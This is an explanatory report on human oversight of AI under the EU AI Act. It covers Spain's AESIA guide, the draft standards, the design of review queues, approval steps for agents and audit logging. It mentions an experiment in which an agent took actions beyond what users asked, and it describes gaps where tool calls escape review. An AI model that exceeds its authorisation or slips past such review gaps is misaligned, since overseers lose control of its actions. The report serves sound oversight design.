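Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, has published the most concrete advice so far in its guide to human oversight (AESIA, 2025). It developed the guide with companies and experts in Spain's regulatory sandbox, a scheme for testing the Act's requirements before they apply. The current version dates from 10 December 2025. The guide is not binding, and the agency intends it as a stopgap until the harmonised standards arrive. It uses two invented cases throughout, a system that proposes how much aid a family should get and a smart insulin pump.

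#### The interface

AESIA makes the provider responsible for supplying a human-machine interface, and wants it to work for non-technical staff as well as engineers. For example, officials who grant aid should be able to see in plain language how accurate the predictions have been, whether similar families get similar results, and the details of every prediction and decision. This information would help them detect anomalies, as Article 14 requires.

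The guide offers much less on the screen where a reviewer handles a single output. Its section on the interface is only a few paragraphs long and refers back to the earlier examples. AESIA concedes that such interfaces for AI are mostly still at an "embryonic" stage. The accompanying list of documents includes eight user manuals for the interface, each tied to one of the Act's other requirements, such as data governance, record-keeping or cybersecurity. None covers how to handle an individual output. AESIA seems to picture the interface mainly as a compliance dashboard, and even an excellent dashboard might not help a reviewer tell whether the assessment in front of them is wrong.

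#### The governance model

In its section on governance, AESIA recommends a team that includes business managers, technical staff, lawyers and auditors. It also recommends procedures that run from the first design to daily use, regular risk assessments, and training for everyone who works with the system, with a test of what they have learned. The provider writes a governance guide, and the deployer adapts it to its own structure.

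In the insulin example, the procedures cover monitoring the patient's readings, responding to alerts from the system or the patient, and validating doses before the patient injects them. AESIA asks for special attention when a new version of the data or the model is introduced. This advice suits text generators well because, if the provider of the recruitment system replaces the underlying language model, the reviewers' knowledge of its usual errors may immediately be out of date.

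AESIA relies on this training to counter automation bias, along with a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces wrong outputs in a test environment.

#### Human in or on the loop

AESIA distinguishes three levels of human involvement. "Human in command", which applies to every system, means a person bears ultimate responsibility and makes the critical decisions. With a "human in the loop", a person intervenes in every action before it takes effect. With a "human on the loop", the system acts by itself and a person can reverse the action afterwards.

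For high-risk systems, AESIA generally recommends a human in the loop, even when there are many actions. It is wary of purely after-the-fact control because harm to a person's fundamental rights can be hard to undo. So in the aid example, the official reviews each family's application and sets the final amount, and in the insulin example, a doctor validates or adjusts each dose the system proposes.

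Checking beforehand makes sense, since a rejected applicant may never learn that there was anything to reverse. But AESIA also acknowledges that there are often too many actions for a person to intervene in each one, and it doesn't explain how a deployer should reconcile this with its recommendation. It sets no workload limit or minimum time for a check. An employer with one HR reviewer and 2,000 applications could technically follow the recommendation by having that person approve an assessment every few seconds.

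AESIA's categories also don't cover a timed release, where an assessment goes out after 24 hours unless the reviewer objects. This is neither in the loop nor on the loop for AESIA, because the reviewer doesn't have to act on every output but can still act before it takes effect. Under Baum and Laux's definition, it is on the loop.

AESIA lets the deployer choose the level of oversight and has the provider build the mechanisms for it. This is slightly at odds with Article 14, which requires the provider to identify the oversight measures before the product goes on sale. A careful provider would at least state in the instructions which levels are acceptable for which uses.

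At either level, AESIA requires a mechanism that deactivates the system immediately. It also mentions a business continuity plan that restores the process the system was supporting, which is close to what a safe state would mean for a text generator. The system must record both the action it proposed or took and the action the person finally took. Comparing the two shows every change a reviewer made, but not whether the reviewer looked at the output before approving it.

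### How far the sources agree

The draft standard and the Spanish guide overlap less than one might expect of two documents about the same article.

| Question | Draft prEN 18229-3 (headings only) | AESIA |
|---|---|---|
| When does a person check? | Afterwards, on an alert, or continuously | Usually before each action takes effect |
| How fast must a person be able to react? | Has a clause on reaction time | Deactivation must be immediate; no time given for anything else |
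| What if there is too much to review? | Has a clause on overload | Still recommends checking each action |
| What can the reviewer do? | Disregard, override, reverse, bring to a safe state | Validate, adjust, reverse, deactivate |
| What about automation bias? | Awareness and testing | Training and a forced error mode |

The biggest difference, in the first row, is that the draft standard has no separate category for AESIA's preferred arrangement. A Spanish provider that followed the guide and built its product around individual approval may have to add alerts or monitoring once the standard is final. AESIA has promised to update the guide as the standards develop, so the two may converge.

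It is also unclear what a reviewer should see while making a decision. AESIA's examples assume that the doctor has the patient's blood readings and that the official has the family's economic and social data, but the guide doesn't require the screen to show this material next to the proposal. Without it, the HR reviewer could have to open a separate file to notice a missing qualification. The draft's clause on helping people interpret outputs might cover this.

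AESIA does not set a minimum share of faulty outputs that reviewers must catch either. It proposes analysing how people respond to deliberate errors, but does not specify what result would be good enough. A provider can therefore follow every recommendation in the guide and still not know whether its oversight is effective, as Article 14 requires.

### The dispute over how the standards are made

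Questions such as how much time a reviewer needs, or how much risk a provider may leave to an employer, are partly political. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 about how private bodies are settling them. According to the Ombudsman, the group objected that the public can't see who sits on JTC 21, whose interests they represent, or what they say in meetings. It also argued that a few large companies dominate the work.

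Corporate Europe Observatory cites two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice to argue that the drafting of harmonised standards should be open, as well as the finished standards. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in disclosing the harmonised standards that the applicants had requested.

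The European Commission disagrees, arguing that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited in the Official Journal, so the 2024 judgment does not extend to drafts, minutes or agendas. It also argues that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which own the copyright. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it doesn't hold information on the experts' affiliations. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and the code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about one another's identity or affiliation.

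The Commission responds to the charge of industry dominance by citing a survey in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. Of the 195 eligible participants, 146 responded, and ETUC cautions that they may not be representative. Headcount is also a weak measure of influence, since a company that pays someone to attend every meeting will probably shape a draft more than an academic who attends occasionally. The Commission considers a central role for industry reasonable because companies are the main users of the standards and the work needs technical expertise.

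During a public enquiry, anyone in a country that belongs to CEN and CENELEC can comment without joining the national standards body, as ETUC points out, but by then the drafters have already made most of the important choices. BSI posted the oversight draft online for comment, and the page shows four comments. People may have sent others by email or through other countries, but four is very few for a document that could determine how people oversee AI in hiring, education and public benefits across the EU.

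In April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked for a meeting to find out whether the Commission has legal means to require more openness from the standards bodies (Anjinho, 2026, letter). In the decision of 25 November, Anjinho found no maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). The Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But Anjinho stressed that transparency is important for measures that play a key role in implementing EU law. She encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and suggested several ways to do so.

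The Commission can decline these suggestions. It does not seem to have replied publicly by early December. A reply may come too late to affect the oversight standard, whose public enquiry in Germany closed seven weeks before the decision.

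## How review queues and reviewer actions are built

The law, the draft standard and the Spanish guide leave most of a review tool's design to the provider. Published designs vary, but most have the same parts in roughly the same order. A model generates an output, and automatic checks scan it for possible problems. A routing rule then determines whether the software releases the output or puts it in a review queue, where it gets a priority and usually a deadline. A reviewer opens it on a review screen and takes an action, and the software then releases the output, holds it or sends it back. Ideally, the reviewers' decisions also lead to changes in the prompts, the checks and the routing rule.

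### Automatic checks and the routing rule

*Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (Jerry, Moreno and Martínez, 2026) describes one of the more complete designs. The system writes medication instructions for patients after a consultation and adapts them to readers such as people with cognitive disabilities or low vision. The paper calls this oversight by design because the rules for involving a person are part of the software from the start.

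The language model fills in a structured page of headings, steps and pictograms, within limits set by accessibility standards. The software then scores the text's readability with two Spanish-language formulas based on word and sentence length. It also uses BERTScore to measure how close the new text is in meaning to the original clinical text, and AlignScore to estimate whether the original supports what the new text states.

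Jerry and colleagues use these scores to pick out texts that need a person's attention, and not to judge whether an instruction is right. This is sensible, because "take one tablet twice a day" is just as readable as "take one tablet once a day", and the wording is nearly identical. Comparing the text with the patient's structured medication data is more likely to catch that sort of mistake. An instruction must go to a reviewer before release if, for example:

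- its readability score is below the threshold for a reader with a cognitive impairment
- it contradicts the medication data on the dose, the timing or the way to take the drug
- it leaves out a warning about a known contraindication or other safety advice

The routing rule also sends outputs to a reviewer if they show high uncertainty or contain "safety-critical segments". Read literally, that phrase would cover almost every medication instruction, since almost all of them state a dose. But the design is meant to avoid reviewing every output by hand, so a hospital would have to define the phrase more narrowly or find enough reviewers to handle everything the rule flags.

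Clinical experts check meaning and facts, accessibility specialists check the presentation, and end users rate how easy the text is to understand. Reviewers can approve, reject or edit an instruction, or ask for a revision, and they give a reason tied to a particular part of the page. Supervisors watch the overall figures and can change the thresholds or the prompt if, for instance, reviewers keep overriding the same kind of output.

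Jerry and colleagues have built this pipeline but report no results from user studies, and they have not yet tested how well the automatic signals match human judgement. They have shown that a team can connect all these parts, but it is still unknown whether a reviewer using them would catch a wrong dose.

A companion paper, *A Human-in/on-the-Loop Framework for Accessible Text Generation* (Moreno and Martínez, 2026), gives example thresholds for sending a simplified text to an expert. The text is sent if its readability score is above 80 but its BERTScore is below 0.85, which suggests that it became easier to read by losing some of its content. Moreno and Martínez intend these numbers to be adjusted for each field and group of readers.

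They also propose a single quality score, weighted 40% for readability, 30% for faithfulness to the original meaning and 30% for structural clarity. An average like this can hide a serious fault. On a scale from 0 to 1, a text that scores 1 for readability and structure but 0.5 for faithfulness gets 0.4 + 0.15 + 0.3 = 0.85, the same as a text that scores 0.85 on all three. A safer rule would send an output to review after any one bad result, whatever the average, as their separate trigger rules do.

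A routing rule can also fail without anyone noticing, because outputs that wrongly pass the checks never reach a reviewer. Moreno and Martínez therefore have experts review 5–10% of outputs even when the system would approve them automatically. They make this sampling mandatory after a model or policy change and turn off automatic approval for content such as drug dosages in discharge reports.

In the recruitment system, a useful check would compare the qualifications in the CV with those in the assessment. If the employer follows the Spanish guide and reviews every assessment, no assessment is released just because it passes the checks, but the checks can still put doubtful assessments near the top of the queue and mark the doubtful passages.

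### Priorities and deadlines

The simplest queue is first come, first served, but a reviewer might reach the most doubtful assessment at the end of a long afternoon. *GAZE* (2025) describes a review tool for video footage that takes reviewers straight to the next flagged item in order of priority, so they don't have to watch everything. An employer could rank assessments by the results of the automatic checks, the time left and the harm a mistake would do. A mistaken "do not interview" can end an application, so it does more harm than a mistaken "interview", which mostly wastes an hour of the hiring manager's time. The queue also needs a maximum waiting time, or low-priority applicants could wait until the vacancy closes.

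The provider has to decide what happens when a review deadline passes. Cloudflare's developer guide *Human in the loop* lists some approval requests that typically wait for minutes, others that wait for months or years, and others that expire at a time the developer sets. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends that systems "fail closed" if a review times out, so the action does not go ahead.

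Failing closed is probably the right default for the recruitment system too, but an applicant whose assessment sits in a locked queue may miss the interviews. The software should therefore alert a second person when the deadline passes and keep the applicant's place open in the meantime.

### What the reviewer sees

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a screen that keeps the source material in view. Their Google system interviews patients by text, then drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps. The team interviewed 10 physicians to design a "clinician cockpit" for checking these drafts. It shows the full transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the message on the right. The physician can edit both drafts before either sending the message or asking for a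 follow-up consultation.

The screen can also show confidence for each claim, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends for responses that contain several. The recruitment system could mark "has never managed staff" as doubtful, for example, and link it to the relevant lines of the CV. Marking claims doesn't reveal omissions, so the screen would also have to highlight the parts of the CV that the assessment ignores. Reviewers might stop reading whatever the software leaves unmarked, so the marking has to be quite reliable.

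Accepting a draft is usually much less work than rejecting it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that reading a code change properly and running the tests takes far more work than clicking "approve". Many interfaces could easily make this worse by letting reviewers approve with one click but requiring a written explanation for a rejection. A fairer design would require the same number of clicks and a short reason in both cases. *GAZE* records a reason code for acceptances as well as changes. Reviewers can still pick the same reason every time without thinking, and reading the material under review will take longer than skipping it under any layout.

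### The design of each action

For each action, the provider has to settle what happens to the output, who may take the action, what reason the software asks for, and what happens if nobody follows up in time. One workable arrangement for the recruitment system would be:

| Action | What happens to the assessment | Who may do it | Reason | If nobody follows up in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | The hiring manager never gets it, and HR writes a manual assessment | Reviewer | Type of fault, with a short note | HR manager gets an alert, and the application stays open |
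| Regenerate | A new draft goes through all the checks, and the old one stays on file | Reviewer, up to a limit | What was wrong with the old draft | New draft stays on hold |
| Flag | The software holds it until someone answers | Anyone who can read it | The doubtful passage | A named deputy gets the flag |
| Modify | The edited version goes through the checks and replaces the original | Reviewer | Needed if facts or the recommendation change | Unfinished edit stays on hold |
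| Escalate | The software holds it and sends it on with a question | Reviewer | The question to answer | It goes to another person with the same authority |

A reviewer who favours or opposes an applicant can regenerate the draft until one supports their view, and the result will look like the system's own assessment. This can take only a few attempts, even when most drafts don't support that view. If the system recommends an interview for a borderline applicant in 30% of its drafts, and the drafts are independent, the chance that at least one of five recommends an interview is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

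There seems to be no published research on how often reviewers do this. An obvious precaution is to limit the number of attempts and show every earlier draft to whoever receives the final one. Vedadi and colleagues limit their system to three automatic revisions of each reply, though for speed. If the recommendation changes from one draft to the next, the system's assessment of the applicant is unstable, and a person should write it instead.

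Flags may go unanswered. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications that use language models, describes escalation paths that specify triggers, named parties and response times, and flags need all three. A shared inbox is a poor place to send flags because each reader can assume that someone else is dealing with them.

When a reviewer changes facts in an assessment, the software can withhold them until the reviewer confirms or changes the recommendation, so that the recommendation stays consistent with the assessment.

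Edits can also introduce new faults. In 60 simulated consultations with actors as patients, Vedadi and colleagues found that physicians' edits did not improve the AI's diagnoses in 93.3% of cases, including 21.7% in which they made them worse. Many of the diagnoses were already right, so there was often little to improve. The cases that got worse are still a good reason to rerun the checks after an edit and keep the original, as *GAZE* does.

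Escalation is useful only if the recipient has something the reviewer lacks, such as knowledge of the job, legal expertise or permission to phone the applicant. A senior HR manager who gets only the same assessment and CV has more authority but no better basis for a decision. In the system by Jerry and colleagues, the escalation policy records which role has to resolve each problem, so a contradictory dose can go to a clinician and a confusing layout to an accessibility specialist.

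### Reversing a release and stopping the system

Once the hiring manager has the assessment, none of the five actions is enough. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for fully restoring the situation that existed before an AI agent acted. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The person undoing the action must already be able to restore that state without another person's help. No outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed version.

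Once the manager reads an assessment, it no longer meets the third condition, and HR can only try to make up for the mistake. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends that the interface show clearly when an action cannot be undone and offer the best alternative, such as a follow-up email. In the recruitment system, the "reverse" button should therefore send a correction to everyone who received the assessment and list the decisions that relied on it.

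A short delay between approving an assessment and sending it, such as 30 minutes, would help a lot because a reviewer who has second thoughts could withdraw the assessment before anyone else reads it.

Restoring an old version can also destroy newer work. In tests on text files, Waghmare and Sufi found that restoring a saved copy erased legitimate changes someone else had made since. Merging the versions worked when the changes were in separate paragraphs, but overlapping changes needed a separate decision. An employer that restores last week's version of an applicant's record could similarly lose the interview notes a colleague added yesterday.

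To bring the system to a safe state, the stop control has to act on the surrounding process as well as the model. It should first halt deadlines and the delivery of approved assessments, then halt text generation, and cancel paused tasks that could resume later. Staff also need a list of applicants who are still waiting.

After a restart, drafts from the faulty version should go back to the start of the queue, even if a reviewer had already approved them.

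### What overseers wanted from an interface

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which people tried an oversight task and then designed a better interface for it. Each workshop had three participants, who were computer science students in two workshops and psychology researchers in the other two. All 12 had graded student work before. In the first session, each participant had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers on paper, with a sample solution, which left less than 15 seconds per answer. The groups then discussed what they needed, and in a second session they made paper mock-ups of an interface.

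Most participants began by grading every test themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and some felt bored or useless. On reflection, they preferred to review selected answers, such as those given no points or full points, or those from students who had narrowly failed. All four groups designed ways to sort or group the answers. Participants also wanted to know how confident the AI was and how it had reached its grades.

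Two groups left out the accept-or-reject decision for each test and included only a button to finish the whole task, because they thought individual decisions would draw people back into grading. One of these groups also separated finding errors from fixing them. It added a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd or funny answers with other tutors, which the group thought would make the work more fun.

Faas and colleagues turned these ideas into 12 design considerations, using a work psychology model called SMART. In this model, good work is stimulating, allows mastery and autonomy, involves other people, and makes tolerable demands. The considerations include how the interface shapes reviewers' understanding of their role, what feedback it gives them, and how it keeps the workload manageable. Faas and colleagues offer these as points to think about because they can conflict. For example, more freedom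 to choose a method can leave reviewers unsure of what their job is.

These findings help explain why reviewers get bored or confused, but the sample is tiny, the task had no urgent decisions, and paper mock-ups can't show whether reviewers would catch more errors. Without an accept button, clicking "finish" also releases grades that nobody looked at along with those that somebody checked. In the recruitment system, this would conflict with the Spanish guide's preference for checking each decision before it takes effect. Reviewers may need both to approve decisions individually and to see the overall pattern, perhaps on separate screens.

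### Approval steps for AI agents

An AI agent carries out tasks by calling tools, which are functions that send an email or change a database record, for example. If the recruitment system can book interviews and write to applicants itself, the reviewer has to check proposed actions as well as text. The natural time to check an action is just before the tool call that carries it out.

LangChain's *Human in the loop*, the documentation for a framework used to build agents, describes how this works. The developer lists the tools that need review. When the model proposes a call to one of them, the software pauses, saves its state and waits for a person, who can make up to four kinds of decision:

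- Approving runs the call as proposed.
- Editing changes the details first, such as the recipient of an email.
- Rejecting refuses the call and sends feedback to the model.
- Responding supplies an answer in place of the tool, for tools whose job is to ask the user a question.

An unanswered request stays pending, so the agent can't act on it when no reviewer is available. But tools that are not on the list run without review, so if a developer adds a new email tool and forgets to list it, the agent can use it without approval. Waghmare and Sufi's software has a safer default: it treats any tool it doesn't recognise as irreversible and asks for approval.

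LangChain also warns that after a large edit, the model may reconsider its approach and run the tool more than once. An applicant could then get two different emails. LangChain adds that a reviewer who uses "respond" to refuse an action may mislead the agent, because the software treats the message as a successful result.

When a rule requires review only under certain conditions, a tool call can run even after the reviewer rejects it. The software checks the condition again when the agent resumes, and runs the tool if the condition no longer holds. Suppose a rule requires review only for emails sent outside office hours, which start at 9:00. If the agent proposes an email at 8:50 and the reviewer rejects it at 9:05, the software sends it anyway. LangChain tells developers to write conditions that always give the same result for the same call.

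OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide to its agent framework, describes a similar pause in which a reviewer approves or rejects a tool call. The interface can also let the reviewer always approve or always reject a tool, which applies that decision to later calls without asking again. This saves time, but if the tool sends email, one careless click could remove review from every later email in the same run. OpenAI also suggests storing a version marker with approvals that may wait a long time, since the model, prompts or tools could change before the reviewer responds.

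Automatic checks are a separate feature in this framework. When several agents work together, input checks run only for the first agent, and output checks run only for the agent that produces the final answer. OpenAI therefore advises developers to put checks next to the tool that performs the action. A check on the final answer would run too late to stop an earlier agent from sending an email.

Even a reliable pause achieves little if the reviewer sees only the name of a tool and a line of settings. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a paper on agents that manage computer networks, proposes giving the reviewer the exact change, the conditions it depends on, the checks already completed, a plan for trying it on a small scale, the steps for undoing it and links to the evidence. For an email to applicants, the equivalent would include the full text, the number of recipients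 and the approved assessment it is based on.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle agents' permissions, adds that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. It also recommends letting users distinguish between denying one action and ruling out a whole approach. With only a "reject" button, an HR officer who rejects a badly worded email can't show whether they want a better draft or don't want the agent to write to rejected applicants at all.

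### Setting limits in advance

Approving every action becomes impractical when an agent takes dozens an hour, and it can miss problems that only appear across many actions. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine an agent that handles a professor's correspondence and declines meetings when the diary is full. Each refusal is reasonable, but over a week most of them fall on students who need supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. A person who checks refusals one by one may not notice this, and by the time a report shows the pattern, the students have already missed their meetings.

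Baum and colleagues propose that the person in charge should also exercise oversight before the agent starts, by writing down what they call a normative agenda. It has four kinds of content, which might look like this for the recruitment agent:

- **Purposes:** fill the vacancy fairly and within six weeks.
- **Authorisation boundaries:** the agent may book interviews but may not send rejections.
- **Considerations:** career breaks are not a weakness, and unusual qualifications deserve a closer look.
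- **Escalation triggers:** the agent hands over to a person if it can't interpret a qualification, or if interview rates for men and women start to diverge.

The agent then works within these limits, and the person inspects what it did and revises the agenda. The cycle repeats because nobody can foresee every case. This works only if people can state the agenda as reasons that allow exceptions, compare the agent's actions with it, and change it quickly enough to affect what the agent does next.

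The proposal supplements approval and stop controls, and Baum and colleagues argue that the combination is compatible with Article 14. The agenda alone would not stop or reverse anything, so they rely on technical safeguards for that, such as monitors that hand control back to a person. They acknowledge that agendas and inspection reports could become "oversight theatre", and that the method takes time many people won't have. The proposal is philosophical, and nobody has tested it as a whole. They conclude that if today's agents can't meet its conditions, organisations should hold off using them for high-risk work.

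An experiment on a simpler version gives some reason for caution. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected each action, and a model reviewed the actions for a second group. The third group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

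The group with rules blocked unwanted behaviour at a rate 20.1 percentage points lower than with individual approval and 14.5 points lower than with the model. Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed most of the decisions, and then approved many of the unwanted actions when prompted. They had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group. The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, but they did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent setting them.

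The study only partly tests anticipatory oversight, because participants set four broad rules once and never revised them after seeing the results. But it does suggest that an agenda that often tells the agent to ask a person would bring back the problems of individual approval. Firm boundaries, such as barring the agent from sending rejections, don't depend on how closely someone reads a request after reviewing many others that day.

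### One assessment from draft to delivery

The recruitment system reads an application for a payroll manager's job and writes four paragraphs recommending "do not interview". It cites a two-year career break and the lack of a payroll certificate. The applicant has a certificate from another country, listed under "Training" near the end of the CV.

The automatic checks show that the assessment omits the certificate and counts the career break as a weakness. Every assessment at this employer waits for a reviewer, so the routing rule can't release this one. The two warnings and the negative recommendation put it near the top of the queue, with a deadline of noon on Tuesday.

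The reviewer opens the item and sees the CV on the left, with the certificate highlighted, and the assessment on the right, with the sentence about the career break marked. Regenerating the assessment would be quick, but a new draft could miss the certificate again, so the reviewer deletes the marked sentence and adds the certificate. The software then prompts the reviewer to confirm or change "do not interview".

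The reviewer doesn't know whether the foreign certificate is equivalent to the one in the job description, so they escalate the assessment to the head of payroll with that question. The head of payroll is on holiday, so after four hours the software passes the question to a named deputy, who recognises the certificate and confirms that it is good enough. The reviewer changes the recommendation to "interview", selects "missed qualification" as the reason and approves the assessment.

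The edited version goes through the checks again and waits 30 minutes. The system then emails it to the hiring manager with a tool that can send only the version the reviewer approved.

By Thursday, reviewers have chosen "missed qualification" for six more assessments, all of them for applicants who listed certificates under "Training". The HR manager stops the system, which freezes the unsent assessments and suspends the closing date. HR staff take over the remaining CVs and search the assessments already sent, where they find two rejected applicants whose certificates had also been missed. The HR manager sends corrections to the hiring managers and reopens both applications, but one of the two jobs has already been filled.

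## What the audit trail must record, and what it can prove

HR staff in the payroll example could find the two wrongly rejected applicants only because the system had kept old assessments and the reviewers' reasons for changing them. An audit trail records, in chronological order, what the system produced and what the reviewer saw and did. The AI Act requires some of this, but less than several compliance guides suggest.

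### What the Act requires

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must technically allow for the automatic recording of events, known as logs, over its lifetime. The text in the European Commission's *Article 12* gives three purposes for which the logs must capture relevant events:

- identifying situations in which the system may pose a risk or undergo a substantial modification
- the provider's monitoring of the system after it goes on sale
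- the deployer's monitoring of the system in use

The Act largely leaves the provider to work out which events these are. *Record-keeping*, from aai-institute, notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record.

The Act sets more specific logging requirements for remote biometric identification. The logs must show at least when each use started and ended, which reference database the system searched, which input data led to a match, and who verified the result. An authority needs the verifiers' identities to check that two different people confirmed a match, as Article 14 requires.

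According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other EU or national law, especially data protection law, can change the period.

Who controls the logs depends on where the system runs. If the software company hosts the recruitment system, it probably holds most of the logs, and the employer could lose access when the contract ends. The vendor Flux Point Studios warns that a system's lifetime often outlasts the contract, so an employer that relies on the software company for logging should at least secure the right to export them.

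Six months is quite a short time to keep hiring logs. If the system starts marking down candidates with career breaks in March and someone notices the pattern in November, an employer that keeps logs only for the minimum period will already have deleted the earliest cases. The provider must keep the technical documentation for 10 years after the system goes on sale. An authority could therefore read in detail how the oversight was supposed to work long after the employer has deleted the logs of what reviewers did.

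These duties start on the same dates as Article 14, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, so they apply to new recruitment systems from 2 December 2027.

### Whether every reviewer action must be in the log

Some compliance guides present the biometric list as if it applied to every high-risk system. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, an unfinished draft, includes the identity of the people involved in oversight among its general minimum requirements. Compliance Kit's *Logging Obligation (Article 12 EU AI Act)* attributes a similar requirement to Article 12(2), but it appears only in Article 12(3), which covers only remote biometric identification. AESIA's guide to records uses separate headings for what a log can generally contain and what a biometric log must contain.

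Article 14 doesn't mention logs, so it doesn't expressly require the recruitment system to record who approved an assessment, or even whether anyone did.

There is a good argument that it must record some reviewer actions anyway. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyse data that let them evaluate whether a system still complies with the high-risk requirements, which include effective human oversight. A provider that never learns how often reviewers block or change assessments would struggle to evaluate this. Overrides are also one of the clearest signs that a system has started to go wrong, so recording them serves the purposes of Article 12.

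But this argument doesn't establish that every click must be recorded with the name of the person who made it. Article 72 lets the provider use data from deployers or other sources, so monthly totals, complaints and occasional tests might be enough. The Commission must adopt guidance on monitoring plans, including a template, by 2 September 2027. That guidance could settle the question, but it would leave providers only three months to change their software.

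The retention duty is also limited to logs that the high-risk system itself generates automatically. If reviewers read and approve the assessments in the employer's separate HR software, the duty may not cover the record of their decisions.

For the recruitment system, the position is roughly this:

| Record | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Events relevant to risk, substantial modification and monitoring | Required | Article 12(2) |
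| Retention of those logs for at least six months | Required, unless other law provides otherwise | Articles 19 and 26(6) |
| How often reviewers block, change or escalate assessments | Probably required in some form | Inference from Articles 12, 26(5) and 72 |
| Who reviewed each assessment, when, and what they did | Prudent | No express duty outside remote biometric identification |
| What the reviewer's screen showed | Prudent | No express duty |

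The records that are prudent to keep may matter most if something goes wrong. An authority can make a reasoned request for the provider to show that its system complies, and can demand access to any logs the provider controls. A provider without records of how people used the review screen would have to rely on its design documents and any tests it had run.

Employers have a similar problem. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, criticises companies that offer an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It recommends evidence showing who the named reviewer is, what authority they have, what triggers an intervention, how issues are escalated, and what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

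### The draft logging standards

Two draft standards fill in some of the detail. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, now covers only logging. It went out for public enquiry on 28 May 2026, and DIN released the German edition in July. The international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, is slightly further along. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that it had reached the final-draft stage, and DIN's project entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), still labels that standard's European version a final draft.

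According to Smith, the international standard supplies the technical content, and the European standard maps it to the Act's requirements. A presumption of conformity depends on that mapping, which only the European standard includes.

The draft of prEN 18229-1, part of which the online shop iTeh Standards shows for free, groups the events to log into five classes:

- events that help analyse hazardous situations in which the system may present a risk
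- other events that help analyse risks to health, safety or fundamental rights
- signs of a potential substantial modification
- events for the provider's post-market monitoring
- events that help the deployer monitor the system in use

As in the Act, only the part on remote biometric identification has a separate heading for the people who review results. Reviewer actions in other systems could still belong to one of the five classes, but the provider would have to decide whether they do.

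The draft's definition of traceability explains this emphasis. For the purposes of Article 12, traceability means being able to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning, in enough detail for an authority or the provider to verify that it matched the version sold and stayed within its intended purpose. A log could meet that definition without recording whether the HR reviewer read the CV.

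Two other provisions are more useful for oversight. The definition of "event" includes an expected change that does not happen, so a provider could log that nobody opened a doubtful assessment before its deadline. And if a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the logs must be kept until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. A job going to another candidate is arguably irreversible harm, so keeping the logs for six months may not be enough.

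ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an earlier draft of the international standard, sorts the triggers for logging into three groups. Operation includes software errors, unusual inputs, and users' requests and their outcomes. Automated monitoring covers attacks, unwanted bias and drift in the model's behaviour. The third group is human oversight. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, explains this as interventions by users or operators. It is unclear whether approving an assessment unchanged counts as an intervention.

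The draft gives a "user override event" as an example of an event type. A log entry can also include a time stamp, a label for its source, the content and a severity level. The provider must explain and justify how it decided which events to log, how accurate the time stamps are, and what limits it set for privacy. It must also specify how the system handles failures such as a full log. If the recruitment system stops logging when storage runs out, for example, there could be no records of the busiest week of hiring.

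### A record for one assessment

Neither standard prescribes a record for a reviewed text. The table uses invented details to show what a useful record could contain for the payroll applicant.

| Field | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model and prompt version | Model 4.2, prompt 17 | Lets staff find every assessment from a faulty version |
| Input reference | Application 2291, CV version 1, job description version 3 | Identifies exactly what the system read |
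| Drafts | One generated, none discarded, full text stored | Shows whether a reviewer regenerated until a draft suited them |
| Check results | First: certificate missing, career break counted as weakness. After edit: no warnings | Shows what the software had detected before the decision |
| Screen | Layout 9, whole CV available, certificate highlighted, both warnings visible | Shows whether the reviewer had a fair chance to spot the fault |
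| Role | HR reviewer R-14, deputy head of payroll P-03 | Shows whether each person had the authority to decide |
| Times | Opened 10:02, escalated 10:09, answered 15:20, reopened 15:29, approved 15:34 | Reveals rushed decisions and slow escalations |
| Actions | Modify, escalate, modify, approve | Separates a correction from a bare approval |
| Reason | Missed qualification | Lets staff count similar faults |
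| Text changed | Career-break sentence deleted, certificate added, "do not interview" changed to "interview" | Shows whether the edit reached the recommendation |
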